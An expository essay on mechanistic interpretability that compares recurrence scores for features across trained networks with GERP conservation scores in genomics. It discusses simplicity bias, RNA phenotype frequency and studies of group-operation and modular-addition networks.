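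$$P(f)=\Pr(\theta:\,f_\theta=f),$$

the total probability of all the settings that produce it.

A single neuron shows the bias. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ is greater than zero. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ can each be only 1 or −1, there are eight settings. Three of them make the neuron output 0 for every input, and the other five each produce a different function. A setting drawn at random is three times as likely to give "always 0" as any one of the other functions, although nothing has selected for it.

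In larger networks, the probabilities differ by orders of magnitude, and simple functions tend to have the highest. The relation is usually written as an upper bound,

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aC(f)-b},$$

where $C(f)$ measures how long a description the function needs, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that do not depend on $f$. If two solutions work equally well but one occupies 95% of the suitable weight space, and training finds solutions in proportion to their volume, a feature of that solution would recur in about 95% of networks. A feature of the other would recur in about 5%.

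Evolution has the same bias. Many genotypes, or DNA sequences, can produce the same phenotype, or trait. *The arrival of the frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) defines a phenotype's frequency as $F_p=N_p/N_G$, where $N_p$ is the number of genotypes that produce it and $N_G$ is the total number of genotypes. To a first approximation, the chance that a mutation leads to the phenotype is proportional to $F_p$. If a population produces one new mutation per generation, a phenotype with frequency 1 in 100 should appear after about 100 generations, and one with frequency 1 in 100 million after about 100 million.

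Schaper and Louis simulated RNA, a molecule whose sequence determines how it folds, and found that common shapes could take over a population even when much fitter but rarer shapes were possible. They call this the "arrival of the frequent", because selection cannot favour a shape that has never appeared. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that the most and least common shapes of RNA molecules only 20 bases long differ in frequency by ten orders of magnitude. Drawing sequences at random predicted the frequency of shapes in natural RNA very well, even though this method ignores selection. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) offers a similar bias towards simplicity as an explanation for why protein complexes are so often symmetrical.

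The number of sequences or weight settings that produce the same result affects GERP and a recurrence score in opposite ways. An RNA shape that many sequences produce can tolerate many mutations, so its bases can change more freely and should tend to have lower GERP scores. In networks, training finds a solution more often when many weight settings produce it, so its features get higher recurrence scores.

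Researchers disagree about how far volume determines which solutions training finds. Some argue that most weight settings with a low training loss also generalise well, so gradient descent can find good solutions without being biased towards them. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note that some earlier experiments supported this claim and others contradicted it. They compared networks trained by gradient descent with a typical random network that classifies every training image correctly.

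They could not find such networks by guessing weights, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. The walk accepts a move to new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$

so it always accepts moves to rarer combinations and often rejects moves to common ones. Since $g$ is unknown, the program raises its estimate for a combination at each visit, and makes the adjustments smaller once it is visiting all combinations about equally often. The table gives the test accuracies for one of their networks on images of handwritten digits.

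| Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The difference generally shrank with more data, though not at every step for every network. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the biases of gradient descent matter most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase. Both could make features recur, but the study measured only accuracy, and equally accurate networks can have different features.

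The same method could sample from all low-loss solutions, which would be an ideal baseline. Researchers could save networks at widely spaced points of the walk and count how often their features match. Each weight in these networks is either 1 or −1, so there is no unlimited range to sample from. But the networks had at most about 152,000 weights, and one run took 645 hours, so the method is far from practical for language models.

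Features can also recur in every network when an equally suitable alternative exists. For the reorderings of five objects, the theory of Jeong and colleagues identifies two smallest sets of features that are enough to solve the task, each spanning 16 of the 120 embedding dimensions. All 20 networks learned the same set. At the start, about 13% of the embedding's squared length lay in each set. When the researchers raised this to 15% for the other set, three of ten networks learned that one instead, and at 18% all ten did. A recurrence score would give the usual set 20 out of 20, wrongly suggesting that the task requires it.

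The winner is probably the standard representation, and the loser the same matrices multiplied by the sign. If so, the result is even closer to the arrival of the frequent, because the loser performs better for a given total size of the weights, as Chughtai and colleagues note. Jeong and colleagues do not know why one always wins. The winner may occupy more of the weight space, or gradient descent may strengthen it faster.

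A bias towards simple solutions can still help someone trying to understand networks. If the most abundant solution is usually the simplest, a recurring feature may belong to the simplest way of doing the task. But a network without the feature would not necessarily perform worse.

### Functional features that do not recur

The opposite error is to overlook a feature because other networks solve the same problem differently. Chughtai and colleagues found that all their networks used what appeared to be the same general algorithm:

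1. Convert the inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, using some representation $\rho$.
2. Multiply them to obtain $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, compute the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when $c=ab$.

Both the choice and the number of representations varied from seed to seed. Besides the sign and standard representations, some networks learned the standard representation multiplied by the sign, or one of two five-dimensional representations. None learned the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the family of possible features is universal, but that which of them each network learns is partly arbitrary.

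This need not contradict the 20 identical outcomes that Jeong and colleagues report, because the two studies counted different things. Chughtai and colleagues counted every representation whose correlation with the output exceeded 0.005, so a network could have several. Jeong and colleagues recorded which of two candidates was stronger. Eight of their 20 networks generalised fully with only 33% to 58% of the embedding's squared length in the expected space, so other features could occupy the rest.

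Modular addition is a more extreme case. With $p=59$, there are 29 possible circles. If each network keeps four, and no frequency is favoured, a given circle will appear in an average of

$$\frac{4}{29}=14\%$$

of other networks. Out of 20 networks, that is about 2.8 matches. With a baseline of 0.10, chance predicts two, so the excess is only 0.8. Yet the network depends on its circles. When Ding and colleagues kept only one circle, the network could not do the task, while three were enough to bring the loss close to zero. Chughtai and colleagues, who used $p=113$, found that excluding the frequencies their networks had learned raised the loss to 5.95, worse than guessing.

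Matching by activation makes these features look entirely unrelated. Take $p=7$ and two neurons that respond to a number $t$ with

$$\cos\frac{2\pi t}{7}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot3t}{7}.$$

The correlation between the two neurons' patterns over the seven numbers is exactly zero. But replacing each $t$ with $3t$ modulo 7, which reorders the numbers 0 to 6 as 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4, turns the first pattern into the second. The neurons do the same job with the numbers arranged differently.

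Later studies have disagreed about what the shared algorithm is. Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023) examined networks trained on reorderings of five and six objects and found that they used cosets. A coset is a set of reorderings related by a smaller group inside the full group, such as all those that send the first object to the third place. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024) found structure that connects the two accounts. In the standard representation, the matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors, just as the reorderings permute the five objects.

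Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. For 45% of their five-object networks, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and took a third of the time needed to check every input. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55%, either the new explanation is incomplete or the proof method is too loose, so it is not yet certain that all the networks work the same way.

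In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that networks trained on modular addition follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For instance, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each neuron responds to a set of possible answers, and the network combines several frequencies to single out the right one. When McCracken and colleagues rescale the frequencies, as in the example with seven numbers, neurons from different architectures look alike. By their account, every network they studied uses this algorithm, though the frequencies vary.

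How often a feature recurs therefore depends on how a researcher describes it. In the example with 29 circles, "a circle with frequency 3" would recur in about 14% of networks, and "a circle with some frequency" would recur in all of them. Biologists also have to choose how to describe what they compare. Zou, who had helped to show that single amino acid changes gave no special signal for echolocation, later led a team that compared more complex properties of whole proteins. The Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in 2025 that this method found evidence of adaptive convergence in known and new candidate genes.

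A more general description of a feature makes chance matches more likely, so it isn't always better. Every circle is faintly present in an untrained network, so "a circle with some frequency" would recur even across untrained networks unless a match required a minimum strength. The baseline has to use the same description as the score. For modular addition, the symmetry of the task determines which features to treat as equivalent. Language has no such simple symmetry, and a researcher who groups features by hand could create the recurrence they hoped to find.

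Networks can also reach different solutions on tasks other than arithmetic. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gave the same further training to both members of 20 pairs of networks with different training histories. After 10,000 updates, their average accuracies were 98.6% and 98.5%, but their internal representations still differed according to their history. They also disagreed on 2.7% of predictions, so they had not learned quite the same function.

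### GERP has no model of selection either

One reply applies to all these objections. GERP's formula has no terms for fitness, population size or how selection removes a variant. It measures a shortage of substitutions, and researchers infer the cause separately. A network score could work the same way, without requiring gradient descent to resemble selection.

Excess recurrence is a legitimate measurement whatever process produced it, but the differences between gradient descent and natural selection affect what a researcher can conclude from it.

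GERP infers purifying selection by elimination. A shortage of substitutions means that either few mutations arose or few spread. Biologists can estimate mutation rates and repair biases separately, and if these do not explain the shortage, purifying selection is the main remaining cause. Some sites that were supposed to be neutral are conserved, which shows that the elimination is imperfect, but there are fairly few alternative explanations.

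Features can recur across networks for more reasons than DNA sequences can be conserved across species, and several have nothing to do with whether the network needs the feature. A feature may recur because it is easy to learn, because many weight settings produce it, or because the networks share a tokeniser or an optimiser. Suitable controls can rule out some of these causes, but the sign representation would pass many of those controls. It comes from the task and training strengthens it, yet removing it barely reduces the network's performance.

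Biologists could also check GERP against protein-coding exons, which they already knew to be functional. Networks trained on group operations could allow a similar check, because mathematics determines which representations are sufficient for the task, and researchers can remove each one and measure how much the loss rises. They could then compare these increases with recurrence scores computed across 50 such networks. A high-scoring representation whose removal barely raises the loss would count as a false positive, and a low-scoring one that its own network needs would count as a miss. The group of reorderings of five objects has only six irreducible representations besides the trivial one, so a useful test would have to include many groups.
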